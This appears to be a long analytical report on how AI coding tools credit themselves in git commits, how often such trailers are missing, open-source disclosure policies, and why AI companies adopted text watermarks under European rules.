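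In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a thread from June 2026, another user kept finding commits signed by Cursor's agent after turning attribution off. Staff said the switch affects only agents on the user's own machine. The cloud agent always commits as "Cursor Agent" and adds the user as co-author. Staff called the missing switch a known gap, gave no date for fixing it, and suggested squashing the commits or using a hook to delete the line. So users who said they couldn't turn the signature off were sometimes mistaken, sometimes probably facing a fault, and correct about the cloud agent.

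### The VS Code episode

Microsoft's VS Code shows how few people may be involved in choosing a default. Version 1.110, released in March 2026, added the setting `git.addAICoAuthor`, which was "off" by default. When a user turns it on, it is supposed to name Copilot as co-author of commits that contain AI-generated code. In April, Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, proposed changing the default from "off" to "all". It's FOSS reports that Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed and merged the proposal on 16 April, without a release note or notice to users.

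Press accounts disagree about the dates, partly because the code changed before users received the update. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* dates the switch to 16 April, when Vasyura merged it. According to Microsoft's issue about the episode on the editor's public tracker, version 1.117 brought the new default to users on 22 April, version 1.118 narrowed it on 29 April, and version 1.119 set it back to "off".

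The new default also exposed a bug that made VS Code credit Copilot with work it hadn't done, even for people who had disabled the editor's AI features. While the setting was off by default, the bug could affect only the few people who had turned it on. After 22 April it could affect anyone who updated the editor and left the setting alone. That was probably most users, since people rarely change settings.

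Their main objection was that the line was false. Cursor's users disliked a line that was usually true, so a defender could fairly ask whether they wanted to hide their use of AI, but that question doesn't apply when no AI was involved. The other objection, which Windows Central used as its headline, was that people could lose their jobs over a false co-author line. An employer that forbids AI tools might treat the trailer as proof that a programmer had used one, and the programmer would find it hard to show that the editor had added it in error.

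The bug also made a Copilot trailer poor evidence that AI helped with a commit made in VS Code during those weeks. Anyone who counts trailers to measure AI use has to allow for that.

Vasyura said he had approved the change and apologised for turning the feature on by default without enough scrutiny. He denied any "ill intent by evil corporation", according to It's FOSS. He said the team wanted to support something that some customers expect of VS Code, and that many similar tools did the same. The correction restored the old default and fixed the detection.

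Microsoft also promised in the issue to ask for users' consent whatever the default. If it does, everyone who sees the prompt will have to choose, including people who would have left the default alone. The share who agree could differ a good deal from the share under a default, as it did with Apple's tracking prompt.

### Audit, demand, publicity and irritation

Legal duties can't easily explain these choices. The companies sell to programmers in many of the same countries, yet in the spring of 2026 some of their tools added a trailer by default and others didn't. The companies' statements and their users' complaints suggest four other motives, though the quality of the evidence varies widely.

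The best documented reason to sign commits is the audit trail, a record that lets someone check later who or what made a change. GitHub names auditing as a purpose of the log link it adds to each commit by Copilot's cloud agent. The link leads to the full record of the session, so a reviewer can see why the agent made a change. Some users build their own audit trail. Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, explains how to make Codex commit under its own name, and mentions the EU's AI Act among the reasons. Vaughan adds that a trailer lets a team require extra approval for AI-written changes and gives it a place to start investigating when one of them breaks something, but concedes that most regulatory frameworks don't yet link their duties to commit attribution.

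Anthropic's settings reference gives no reason for Claude Code's default. The design partly suits an audit, since the trailer names the model and cloud sessions add a link. But any programmer can switch this record off with one setting, so an audit trail is unlikely to be the only purpose.

Customer demand is also documented, but only by the companies themselves. Vasyura cited it for VS Code, and Cursor's staff said that some users wanted to track AI's contributions, but neither gave numbers. One user in the Cursor thread traced the feature to a single forum request that drew little interest. Vasyura's remark about similar tools suggests a simpler process, in which companies copy each other and the first default becomes the normal one. Something like this happened at OpenAI. Vaughan recounts that someone in a discussion on the Codex project had pointed out that Claude Code already credited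 itself.

No vendor has said that it adds trailers for free publicity, so that motive is an inference. Several Cursor users described the trailer as marketing, and one suspected that the company wanted to inflate its usage figures. There is some circumstantial evidence for the publicity motive. Claude Code's line in pull requests links to the product's website, which doesn't help with an audit. GitHub shows co-authors by name, so everyone who reads the project's history sees the product's name in the trailer. One user also noticed that Cursor's agent account was earning GitHub badges for its co-authored work.

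The same facts would also fit if the vendor merely wanted AI use to be visible, because any line that identifies the tool also advertises it. OpenAI's behaviour counts a little against the publicity theory. It has as much to gain from free advertising as its competitors, yet it added a trailer later than Anthropic and seems to have left it off by default. The advertising also may not work. One Cursor user said that a tool naming itself as co-author would be a reason never to use it.

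User complaints led Microsoft to apologize and return its default to "off". Similar complaints at Cursor led only to better documentation. The companies may have responded differently because Microsoft's trailer was often false while Cursor's was mostly just unwelcome, or because many VS Code users want nothing to do with AI. Fear of irritating users might also explain Codex's default, but OpenAI has given no reason for it.

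Users also have reasons to remove the trailer. VelvetShark's guide mentions wanting to be the sole author, workplace rules about contributions, and not wanting an AI in one's GitHub contribution graph. It ends by joking that Claude's help is now the reader's "little secret". In the March thread about Cursor, the user who asked for a switch said that some teams forbid any mention of AI tools in commits. A default trailer causes trouble for members of such a team even if everyone knows they use AI.

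### "Co-authored-by" or "Assisted-by"?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "author". GitHub lists anyone named in a "Co-authored-by" line among a commit's authors. Some open-source projects now ask for an "Assisted-by" line, which records that a tool helped and leaves the human as the only author.

Crush, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, lets users choose whether and how its commits disclose AI use. A code change from December 2025, *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*, replaced a yes-or-no option with three choices: no trailer, "co-authored-by" or "assisted-by". The default was still "co-authored-by". Users who object only to naming a machine as an author can now choose "assisted-by", whereas before they had to remove the disclosure altogether.

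The argument for "Assisted-by" is that an author must be able to answer questions about the work and take the blame for it, and only the person who commits the code can do that. The label also avoids some side effects that annoyed Cursor's users, such as badges for the agent's account and a stranger listed as a co-author of a private project. "Made-with: Cursor" has much the same effect, though Cursor's staff did not explain the change of wording in these threads.

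One argument for "Co-authored-by" is that more people will notice it, because GitHub displays co-authors beside the commit, while readers have to open the full message to find an "Assisted-by" line. It may also be more accurate, since "assisted" understates the tool's role when an agent has written an entire change and the programmer has only approved it. Perhaps for this reason, Copilot's cloud agent names the human as co-author of the agent's work.

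Tietze's method goes further by setting Codex as both the Git author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the history. That makes the agent's commits easy to find, but they no longer show which person gave the agent the task unless someone adds a trailer with the programmer's name.

Changing the label to "Assisted-by: Copilot" would not have helped the VS Code users whose work Copilot had never touched, because the new label would have been just as false. It also does not remove the disclosure penalty, because a colleague or maintainer who thinks less of AI-written code will react to either label.

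## How often are co-author trailers missing from AI-written code, and why?

Nobody seems to have published an opt-out rate for co-author trailers. Researchers count the trailers they can find, and the vendors' documentation of the settings gives no usage figures. A vendor could calculate the rate if its software reported users' settings, but outsiders see only the finished commits. When a programmer turns off Claude Code's trailer, the tool writes the commit message without one, and git does not record the omission.

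Public configuration files could provide part of the answer, because some projects store their agents' settings alongside their code. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) provides the full text of agent configuration files from 4,738 GitHub repositories. These include 472 settings files, which anyone could search for attribution settings that remove the trailer. The search would find projects that turn the trailer off for everyone, but it would miss programmers who turn it off only for themselves, because personal settings stay on their own computers. Most projects also share no settings. Only 415 of the 2,525 repositories with Claude Code configuration had a settings file.

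The remaining evidence is indirect. Below, a "signed" commit is one that names an AI agent as author or co-author. This kind of signing is unrelated to the cryptographic signatures in Content Credentials.

### Projects that use agents but have few signed commits

In one project the true share of AI-written commits is known. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a team's use of language models to translate a proof from theoretical computer science into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Language models generated the code in all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them (28.4%) name an agent, 464 through the agent's own account and 324 through a trailer. The other 1,990 look like human work. Early in the project, agents running on team members' computers committed under those people's names. The team reported all this itself. One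 project can't give a general rate, but this one shows that most AI-written commits can lack a label even when nobody wants to conceal the use of AI.

Other researchers look for projects that contain an agent's configuration files but no signed commits. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,794 GitHub projects created after August 2025 and compared them with a much larger set of older projects. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) took a similar approach to 2025 commits from projects in three programming languages. It found 48,563 signed agent commits, in only 1,219 of the 2,168 repositories with agent files.

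| Study | Repositories with signs of agent configuration | Share with no signed agent commit |
|---|---|---|
| Robbes and colleagues, new projects | 7,680 | 27% |
| Robbes and colleagues, older projects | 18,768 | 35% |
| Galster and colleagues | 4,738 | 28% |
| Hora and Robbes | 2,168 | 44% |

These percentages count repositories, so they do not show what share of commits is unsigned. A project with one signed commit and a thousand unsigned ones counts as signed. Some of the projects may have no AI-written commits, because someone added a configuration file and then stopped using the agent, or because the file only guides a chat assistant that never makes commits. Robbes's team considered these explanations in *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study of 128,018 repositories, but thought it more likely that the projects were still using agents.

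Commit sizes also suggest that some AI-written code is unmarked. In the older projects studied by Robbes and colleagues, the median commit with no sign of AI added 10 lines. In the new projects it added 29, almost as many as the median AI-assisted commit in the older ones (30). They think it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more code per commit, and suspect that many of these commits are unmarked agent work. New projects may have larger commits anyway, though, because people are still writing the basic code.

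Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, avoid that problem by following the same 1,226 established repositories over several years. The median commit labelled human changed 16 lines in both 2020–21 and 2023–24, before coding agents became common, and 21 lines between June 2025 and August 2026. This much smaller increase fits the same explanation, but it would also fit people using AI in ways that never produce a trailer, such as copying code from a chat window.

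That may have happened in a university course. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, examined the repositories of students who took a device-design course at Cornell Tech in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Of 181,555 commits, 23,065 remained after they excluded instructors, bots and work outside the teaching term, and none of these had an agent trailer. Only the 2025 class could have been expected to produce any, since Claude Code didn't exist before that year.

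Among active repositories in the 2025 class, 66% named at least one AI tool in a README, the document that introduces a project, and 42% credited a tool with a particular piece of work. The 66% doesn't measure AI-written code, because some students named AI models they had built into their devices. Students who wrote that Claude or ChatGPT had helped with their code did disclose AI use, but a researcher who counted only trailers would have found nothing.

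### Searches that find only signed commits

Studies that find AI-written commits by their trailers can count the signed commits but not the unsigned ones. Hora and Robbes checked 500 of their agent commits by hand and found that all 500 named an agent, which makes false matches unlikely but doesn't show how many agent commits their search missed. A larger study, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), has the same limit. It covers about 7.8 million commits with Claude's trailer, from 185,517 authors, and assumes that Claude Code adds the trailer to every commit. Its data therefore leaves out anyone who turned the trailer off from the start.

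Researchers can also miss signatures that are there, because some agents sign as the commit's author and others only in the commit message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several search methods, and reports that a search using only one method can miss the great majority of them.

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, concluded that programmers use AI widely but rarely credit it. Of the 14,300 commits in the study, drawn from 7,393 repositories, 95.2% contain AI attribution, but only 29.5% explicitly credit a tool with writing or generating something. Kraishan found the commits by searching for words such as "Copilot" and "Claude", so nearly all of them were bound to mention AI, and the 95.2% doesn't measure how many programmers use it.

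Most of the remaining commits, 64.8% of the sample, only mention a tool. Kraishan's example is "Adding Copilot support", which describes a software feature and could have been written without AI. So the sample doesn't show that programmers failed to credit AI in two-thirds of commits. It is also unclear which projects the figures describe. Kraishan reports keeping only repositories with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark), but 92.8% of the commits in the final sample come from repositories with fewer.

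Of the commits that mention Claude, 80.5% credit it explicitly, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan attributes this difference to the cultures of the tools' users and to Anthropic's emphasis on transparency. The default settings are a simpler explanation, since Claude Code adds its credit automatically, while a programmer who accepted Copilot's suggestions normally had to type one. The timing also fits this explanation, as explicit credit rose from under 2% of AI-related commits in early 2024 to 59% in September 2025, a few months after Claude Code's general release, and then settled at around 40%.

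Kraishan's search finds only messages that contain the word "Claude", so it misses those from users who turn off the trailer and don't mention Claude. The other 19.5% of Claude's users therefore can't be assumed to have opted out.

### Can software recognise unsigned commits?

If AI-written commits have a recognisable style, a detector might find the ones without signatures. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a model to tell which of five agents had made a pull request. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 97.2%, but it recognised only 57% of Claude Code's requests. The data contained no human-written requests, so the result shows that agents differ from each other but not that software can tell an agent from a person.

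For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) added 6,618 pull requests that an existing dataset labelled human. Before training the detector, Ghaleb removed trailers, links and the tools' names, so it had to rely on other features. The detector reached an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of AI and human requests. Almost all the useful information was in the descriptions and commit messages, with very little in the code.

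Ghaleb also found explicit signs of AI use in 334 (5.0%) of the requests labelled human. These requests disclosed AI use, but the dataset had classified them by the account that submitted them, so the 5.0% measures labelling errors, not missing trailers. The detector scored 10.5% of the human-labelled requests as more likely AI-made than not. Ghaleb treats this as an upper bound, but a detector trained on AI-made requests mislabelled as human may also miss similar ones.

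Some agents are harder than others to detect without their signatures. When Ghaleb removed these, the F1 score for recognising Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Copilot remained easy to recognise because 97% of its pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan".

Horikawa and colleagues tested detection under more realistic conditions, using 7.8 million commits. They labelled the commits by their signatures, hid the signatures from the detectors, and kept the true proportion of agent commits, which was 5.9%. Their best detector found about half of the agent commits, and only a third of the commits it flagged were labelled as agent work. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits, it would find 29 of the 59 agent commits and also flag 59 that carry a human label. Ghaleb's test used equal numbers of AI and human requests, which hides this problem because false alarms make up a much larger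 share of flagged commits when most commits are human.

The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, against 10 for a human one. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, one of their detectors rated Claude Code's commit as more likely to be AI-written than the human one only about 54% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. A programmer who tells the agent to leave out the trailer could therefore remove most of the remaining evidence by also asking for short messages.

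### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Even an unreliable detector can give a good estimate of the total number of agent commits if researchers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 2,000 of 10,000 unsigned commits, or 20%. Earlier tests showed that it catches 90% of agent commits and wrongly flags 5% of human ones.

Let *s* be the true share of agent commits among the 10,000. The flagged commits consist of 90% of the agent commits and 5% of the human ones:

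0.20 = 0.90*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.176

So agents made about 1,765 of the unsigned commits. The detector would catch 1,588 of these and wrongly flag 412 human commits, giving the 2,000 flags. If the same projects also contain 3,000 signed agent commits, agents made 4,765 commits in total, and 37% of them are unsigned.

The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. This table keeps everything else the same:

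| Human commits wrongly flagged | Estimated agent commits among the 10,000 unsigned | Share of all agent commits that are unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,954 | 39% |
| 5% | 1,765 | 37% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 29% |
| 15% | 667 | 18% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |

The estimate also depends on the detector's catch rate. If the detector catches only 50% of agent commits and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the estimate rises to 3,333, which would mean 53% of agent commits are unsigned.

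Researchers don't know either rate for the commits they care about. Horikawa and colleagues measured the catch rate on commits whose makers had left the signature on, after hiding the signatures themselves. They acknowledge that finding these masked commits is a different task from finding undisclosed ones. Someone who removes the signature may also edit the message or ask for a different style. When Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector only on other agents and used the threshold chosen for those agents, it caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

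The false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate, because that requires commits known to be human. Horikawa and colleagues' figures imply that their best detector flags about 6% of the commits labelled human. But that label only means that nobody found a signature, so some of the 6% may be unsigned agent commits. Using 6% as the false-alarm rate to correct the results for those same commits would always give an estimate of zero unsigned agent commits. Commits from before 2021 can safely be treated as human, but people's own messages and changes have grown longer since then, so the old commits would probably give too low a rate.

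Researchers could get a better estimate by recording the work of a sample of programmers who agree to it. They would then know which commits an agent had made and could count how many lacked trailers.

### Why a missing trailer doesn't mean someone turned it off

Many unsigned agent commits come from people who never changed a setting, because some tools don't sign by default. Codex probably doesn't, and Robbes and colleagues think the agents Pi and OpenCode may not either. Even a perfect count of unsigned agent commits would therefore not give the opt-out rate.

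People commit some AI-written code themselves, so no agent has the chance to add a trailer. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after projects accept it, notes that commits labelled human may contain pasted agent output or suggestions accepted in the editor. An agent working on the programmer's computer may also commit under the programmer's name, or the model may omit the trailer despite being instructed to add it.

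Squashing removes some trailers too. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) shows the history of Microsoft's VS Code, where a squashed contribution appears next to one that kept its separate commits. Projects differ in how often they squash, and the differences aren't random, so researchers can't apply the same correction to all of them. Squashing can also overstate the amount of AI-assisted code. If one of ten commits had a trailer and the combined message keeps it, all the code in the new commit looks AI-assisted.

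The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the 1,765 unsigned agent commits break down like this:

| Reason the trailer is missing | Commits |
|---|---|
| The tool ships with the trailer off | 700 |
| The programmer pasted the code from a chat window | 400 |
| The project lost the trailer when squashing | 300 |
| The programmer turned the trailer off | 365 |

Tools that sign by default made 3,665 of the commits. Of these, 3,000 are still signed, 300 lost their trailers and 365 (10%) have none because the user turned them off. By comparison, 37% of all agent commits are unsigned. The 10% is a share of commits, not users, so the share of users who opted out could be lower.

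This also limits what researchers can conclude from the real figures. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) reports that 45.2% of pull requests in a dataset of coding agents' work have a co-author trailer on at least one commit. The other 54.8% include requests that need no trailer because the agent is the author. Some trailers may name human colleagues.

### Do signed commits get a harsher review?

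Programmers might remove trailers because they expect a disclosure penalty. The best way to measure this penalty would be to show reviewers the same change and randomly choose who sees it with the trailer. Kraishan's study is observational, so it can only compare reactions to different commits.

Kraishan linked 3,239 of the commits to pull requests and compared 311 that explicitly credited AI with 2,897 that only mentioned a tool. The explicitly credited commits drew an average of 3.68 comments, against 3.05 for the others. About 38% of the comments on credited commits contained questions, against 31% for the others, and Kraishan's statement that disclosure brought 23% more questions is based on this difference. The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly. Comments on the credited commits were slightly more negative, but the tone was close to neutral in both groups.

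Kraishan calls the extra comments and questions a "scrutiny tax" and sees them as curiosity, not hostility. The effect is small, and the comparison is weak because the two groups contain different kinds of work. Someone who credits Claude with a new feature may get more questions than someone who fixes a bug in the project's Copilot support, even if reviewers don't care who wrote the code. The comparison also leaves out the most relevant group, programmers who used AI and removed every mention of it.

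The dataset of agents' pull requests shows a much larger difference. Projects accepted 80.6% of the requests in which a human-looking name appeared as both author and committer, but only 41.3% of those that named only bots. Some of this gap could be a penalty for visible AI authorship. But a person who commits an agent's work under their own name may have checked it first or may already be known to the project, and requests made entirely by a cloud agent may involve different tasks. Nobody has manually checked the method that sorted the names, either, so the 39-point gap isn't a reliable measure of the penalty.

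Leaving out a co-author trailer does not guarantee a better reception. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits named an agent. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. It is unclear who was right. In a project where people already suspect AI use, an honest trailer might hurt a contributor less than having none.

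### What open-source projects ask contributors to disclose

Some projects have written rules on AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 60 (51%) welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 allowed them and 26 discouraged or banned them. Hora and Robbes also counted 60 policies that require disclosure, which is about half of the policies but only 6% of the repositories. That count may be slightly too high, because one of the projects they list as requiring disclosure, Electron, only encourages it.

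Projects differ in where they ask contributors to disclose AI use. Electron wants an "Assisted-By" trailer in the commit message. The Linux kernel also asks for an "Assisted-by" line, naming the tool and the model. Only humans may add the kernel's "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, wants disclosure in the pull request description. HashiCorp's Terraform asks people who submit work through an AI agent to say so in the title. A contributor to Deno or Terraform can follow the rules and leave no trailer, so a missing trailer doesn't always mean a lack of disclosure.

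Projects also disagree about whether disclosure matters. ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require it because it regards AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard. Others require contributors to disclose "significant" or "substantial" AI help, but leave them to decide what that means.

Banning AI-written code gives contributors a reason to remove the trailer. The image editor Aseprite has a policy against accepting code that AI generated or co-authored. Claude Code's trailer would identify a contribution as forbidden, so someone who ignores the policy may get the code accepted by turning the trailer off. A drop in trailers after a ban therefore wouldn't show whether contributors submitted less AI-written code, disclosed it less often, or both.

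There is little evidence on whether disclosure rules change what people do. Hora and Robbes say it is unclear whether disclosure appears in issues, pull requests and commits. Researchers could test this by comparing projects before and after they adopt a rule with similar projects that have none. The Cornell Tech course provides a little evidence. Its policy required students to disclose AI use in every year studied, but all the 2023 student groups interviewed by Parreira's team said they had used generative AI, mostly more than they had disclosed. Volunteers on an open-source project may behave differently from students in a graded course.

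Horikawa and colleagues suggest that maintainers who need to know about AI use should require a trailer and check for it automatically when someone proposes a change. A check that looks only for an AI trailer can't tell a human-written commit from an AI-written one whose author removed the line. The open-source project PicoClaw has a rule that would suit an automatic check better, requiring every pull request to say whether AI wrote all of the code, most of it, or little or none. Because people who used no AI must answer too, a check could detect a missing answer, though not a false one.

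## Why did AI companies leave text unmarked, and why do some now mark all of it?

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so a user can't remove it by deleting one line, as a programmer can with a co-author trailer. AI companies have known how to make one for several years, but Google was the only company with a text watermark in use when mvidmar, a newsletter writer, surveyed the industry shortly before the European rules took effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral then announced theirs within four months of each other.

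### How word choices can carry a pattern

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a random number normally determines which of the likely ones comes next. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces this random number with one computed from a secret key and the few words that came before. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the text agrees with it more often than would be expected by chance.

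*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID-Text, works. The software uses a hash function to turn the key and the last four tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It then uses that number to give every token in the vocabulary a separate score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.

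With three rounds, the model draws eight candidates for the next token according to its usual probabilities, so a very likely token may appear several times. The software pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair with the higher first-round score, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their second-round scores, and the third-round scores decide which of the last two becomes the next token. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates, but a faster calculation can be used instead of drawing them all.

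The winner tends to have high scores, and the detector checks for this by recomputing every token's scores from the finished text and the key, then averaging them. Checking takes little compute because the detector doesn't need the language model itself.

A single round shows where the pattern comes from. If the two candidates are different words, the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is three in four, so the winner's average score is 0.75. If the model has drawn the same word twice, there is nothing to choose between, and the average stays at 0.50. When the two draws match a share *c* of the time, the average score is therefore

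0.75 − 0.25*c*

If the draws match 80% of the time, marked text averages 0.55. If the model is certain of the next word, *c* is 1 and the average is 0.50, the same as in unmarked text. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica". So a watermark is weakest where the wording is forced, as in sums, names and quotations. Larger models tend to be more certain of their next word, according to Dathathri and colleagues, so better models may be harder to watermark.

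### Why short texts are hard to check

Suppose, for simplicity, that each token gets one score of 0 or 1, and that the scores average 0.50 in unmarked text and 0.55 in marked text. The average in any one passage will differ from these values by chance. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is, and for scores like these it is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. At 200 tokens it is about 0.035, so the expected gap of 0.05 is about 1.4 standard errors. At 800 tokens the standard error is half as large, so the gap is about 2.8 standard errors.

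A detector also needs a cut-off above which it reports a watermark. If the cut-off is set so that 1% of unmarked texts are wrongly reported, which takes an average 2.33 standard errors above 0.50, the simplified watermark performs like this:

| Length in tokens | Expected gap, in standard errors | Marked texts the detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 800 | 2.8 | 69% |
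| 1,600 | 4.0 | 95% |

Real watermarks do better because they collect more evidence from each token, which is why SynthID-Text uses many rounds. OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at the same 1% target (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If every passage carried equally strong evidence, a detector that caught 80% at 200 tokens should catch about 98% at 400. Detection probably falls short of that because some passages leave the model much less choice than others. OpenAI reports "substantially lower" detection for mathematics.

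Editing weakens a watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed. In SynthID-Text, each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it, so changing one token can spoil the scores of five. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% (0.75⁵) keep their original scores. Detecting the watermark with the same confidence would then require a passage about 18 times as long. OpenAI's textGrain may work differently in detail, but its detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed.

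Text length helps to reconcile two claims about how easily the mark disappears. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. In an August 2026 column for GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that removal is harder than many people assume, because researchers testing similar schemes could still detect the pattern after a person had thoroughly paraphrased the text, provided there was enough of it. A book chapter that loses most of its pattern can still be long enough for detection, but an email is too short.

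A watermark is also a poor substitute for a missing co-author trailer because commit messages are short. A typical Claude Code commit message has only about 100 tokens.

### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before the law required one. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents and people familiar with the matter, that the company had debated the watermark for about two years and that it had been ready to release for about one. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). The documents put its effectiveness at 99.9%, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the passages were or whether anyone had edited them.

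OpenAI had run two surveys in April 2023. In one, people around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. Most reports left out a condition in the *Journal*'s passage, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog. These users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. The survey therefore measured how users would respond if OpenAI marked its text before its rivals did, and it gives little evidence of what they would do if every chatbot marked its text.

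It also recorded what people said they would do, which is often more drastic than what they do. The two results are compatible, because someone can want a teacher or an editor to be able to detect AI text in general and still prefer that their own text goes undetected.

After the report, OpenAI updated an earlier blog post to give its own reasons. It said the watermark resisted simple paraphrasing, but people could get round it by having another model reword the text. It also said the watermark might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who are not native English speakers, in a passage that BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* reproduces. The company was also looking into metadata for text. Both reasons are real problems, but they still applied in October 2026 when OpenAI announced a watermark anyway, so they can't have been decisive on their own.

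### Google's test on live users

Before Google began watermarking Gemini's answers in 2024, it sent a random fraction of users' questions to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to the ordinary version. Dathathri and colleagues compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million answers. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both slightly in the watermark's favour and well within the range expected by chance. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

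The watermark also slowed text generation only slightly. On one of Google's smaller models, a 30-round tournament raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Google then switched the watermark on throughout the Gemini chatbot. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google also released the software for others to use.

Google's experiment and OpenAI's survey measured different things. In Google's experiment, people rated Gemini's answers without being able to see the watermark, and it had no effect on their ratings. OpenAI told its survey respondents about the watermark and asked them to imagine a rival without one. Google's result rules out a loss of quality large enough for users to notice, but a blind test can't measure the fear of being caught using AI.

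### Two firms and a rule

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might hold back a watermark that costs almost nothing and that the public supports. Two firms, A and B, sell similar chatbots, and each earns 10 when neither marks its text. If only one firm marks its text, it loses users worth 3 to the other. Each firm that marks also adds 1 to each firm's earnings, perhaps because readers trust AI text more when they can check it. In each cell, A's earnings come first.

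| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 12, 12 | 8, 14 |
| **A doesn't mark** | 14, 8 | 10, 10 |

A earns less by marking its text whatever B does. It earns 8 instead of 10 if B doesn't mark, and 12 instead of 14 if B does. The same is true for B, so neither marks and each earns 10, although both would prefer the 12 they would earn if both marked. A private promise to mark wouldn't help much, because each would gain by breaking it.

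Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 4 on any firm that doesn't mark its text. If B marks, A earns 12 by marking and 10 by not marking. If B doesn't, A earns 8 by marking and 6 by not marking. The same is true for B, so both firms mark and each earns 12. Any fine above 2 has this effect, because marking loses a firm 2 (3 in lost users, less the 1 it gains). A modest fine is therefore enough, as long as it applies to both firms.

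A third company outside the law's reach could leave A and B worse off than when nobody marked anything. If it leaves its text unmarked and takes users worth 2.5 from each of them, A and B end up with 9.5. Etzioni points to xAI's Grok, which he says has no watermark, and to models that people can download and run themselves. Dathathri and colleagues also point to open models, where a company can't easily enforce a watermark because someone else is running the software.

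Google is harder to explain, because it marked Gemini's text when no law required it and its main rivals didn't. The example can account for this if a firm that marks alone loses much less than 3. If only users worth 0.5 would leave, the firm earns 10.5, which is more than 10, so it has reason to mark without a law. Google may have had reason to expect a small loss, since its users had shown no sign of noticing the watermark, and a hidden mark is little threat to anyone while few people can check for it. Google may also value the mark more than other firms do, for example for recognising its own output on the web, though Dathathri and colleagues present it as a matter of accountability and transparency.

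Almost any behaviour fits that explanation if one can choose the payoffs afterwards. The order of events is better evidence. For nearly two years, Google's largest rivals did not follow its example, even though its software was free. Three of them followed in the four months after the European duty began, and all three gave the law as a reason. So a law wasn't necessary for every company, but it seems to have been necessary for most.

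### Claude marks text everywhere

Anthropic disclosed its watermark on 10 August 2026 in an updated help article, according to PPC Land. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* takes the choice of a help page over a product launch as a sign that the company sees the watermark as compliance rather than a feature. The news spread quickly, and Anthropic published a longer explanation on 14 August. The company had signed the EU's code of practice in July. About 190 organisations signed the code, but only 82 signed its section on marking, Etzioni notes. Those 82 include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

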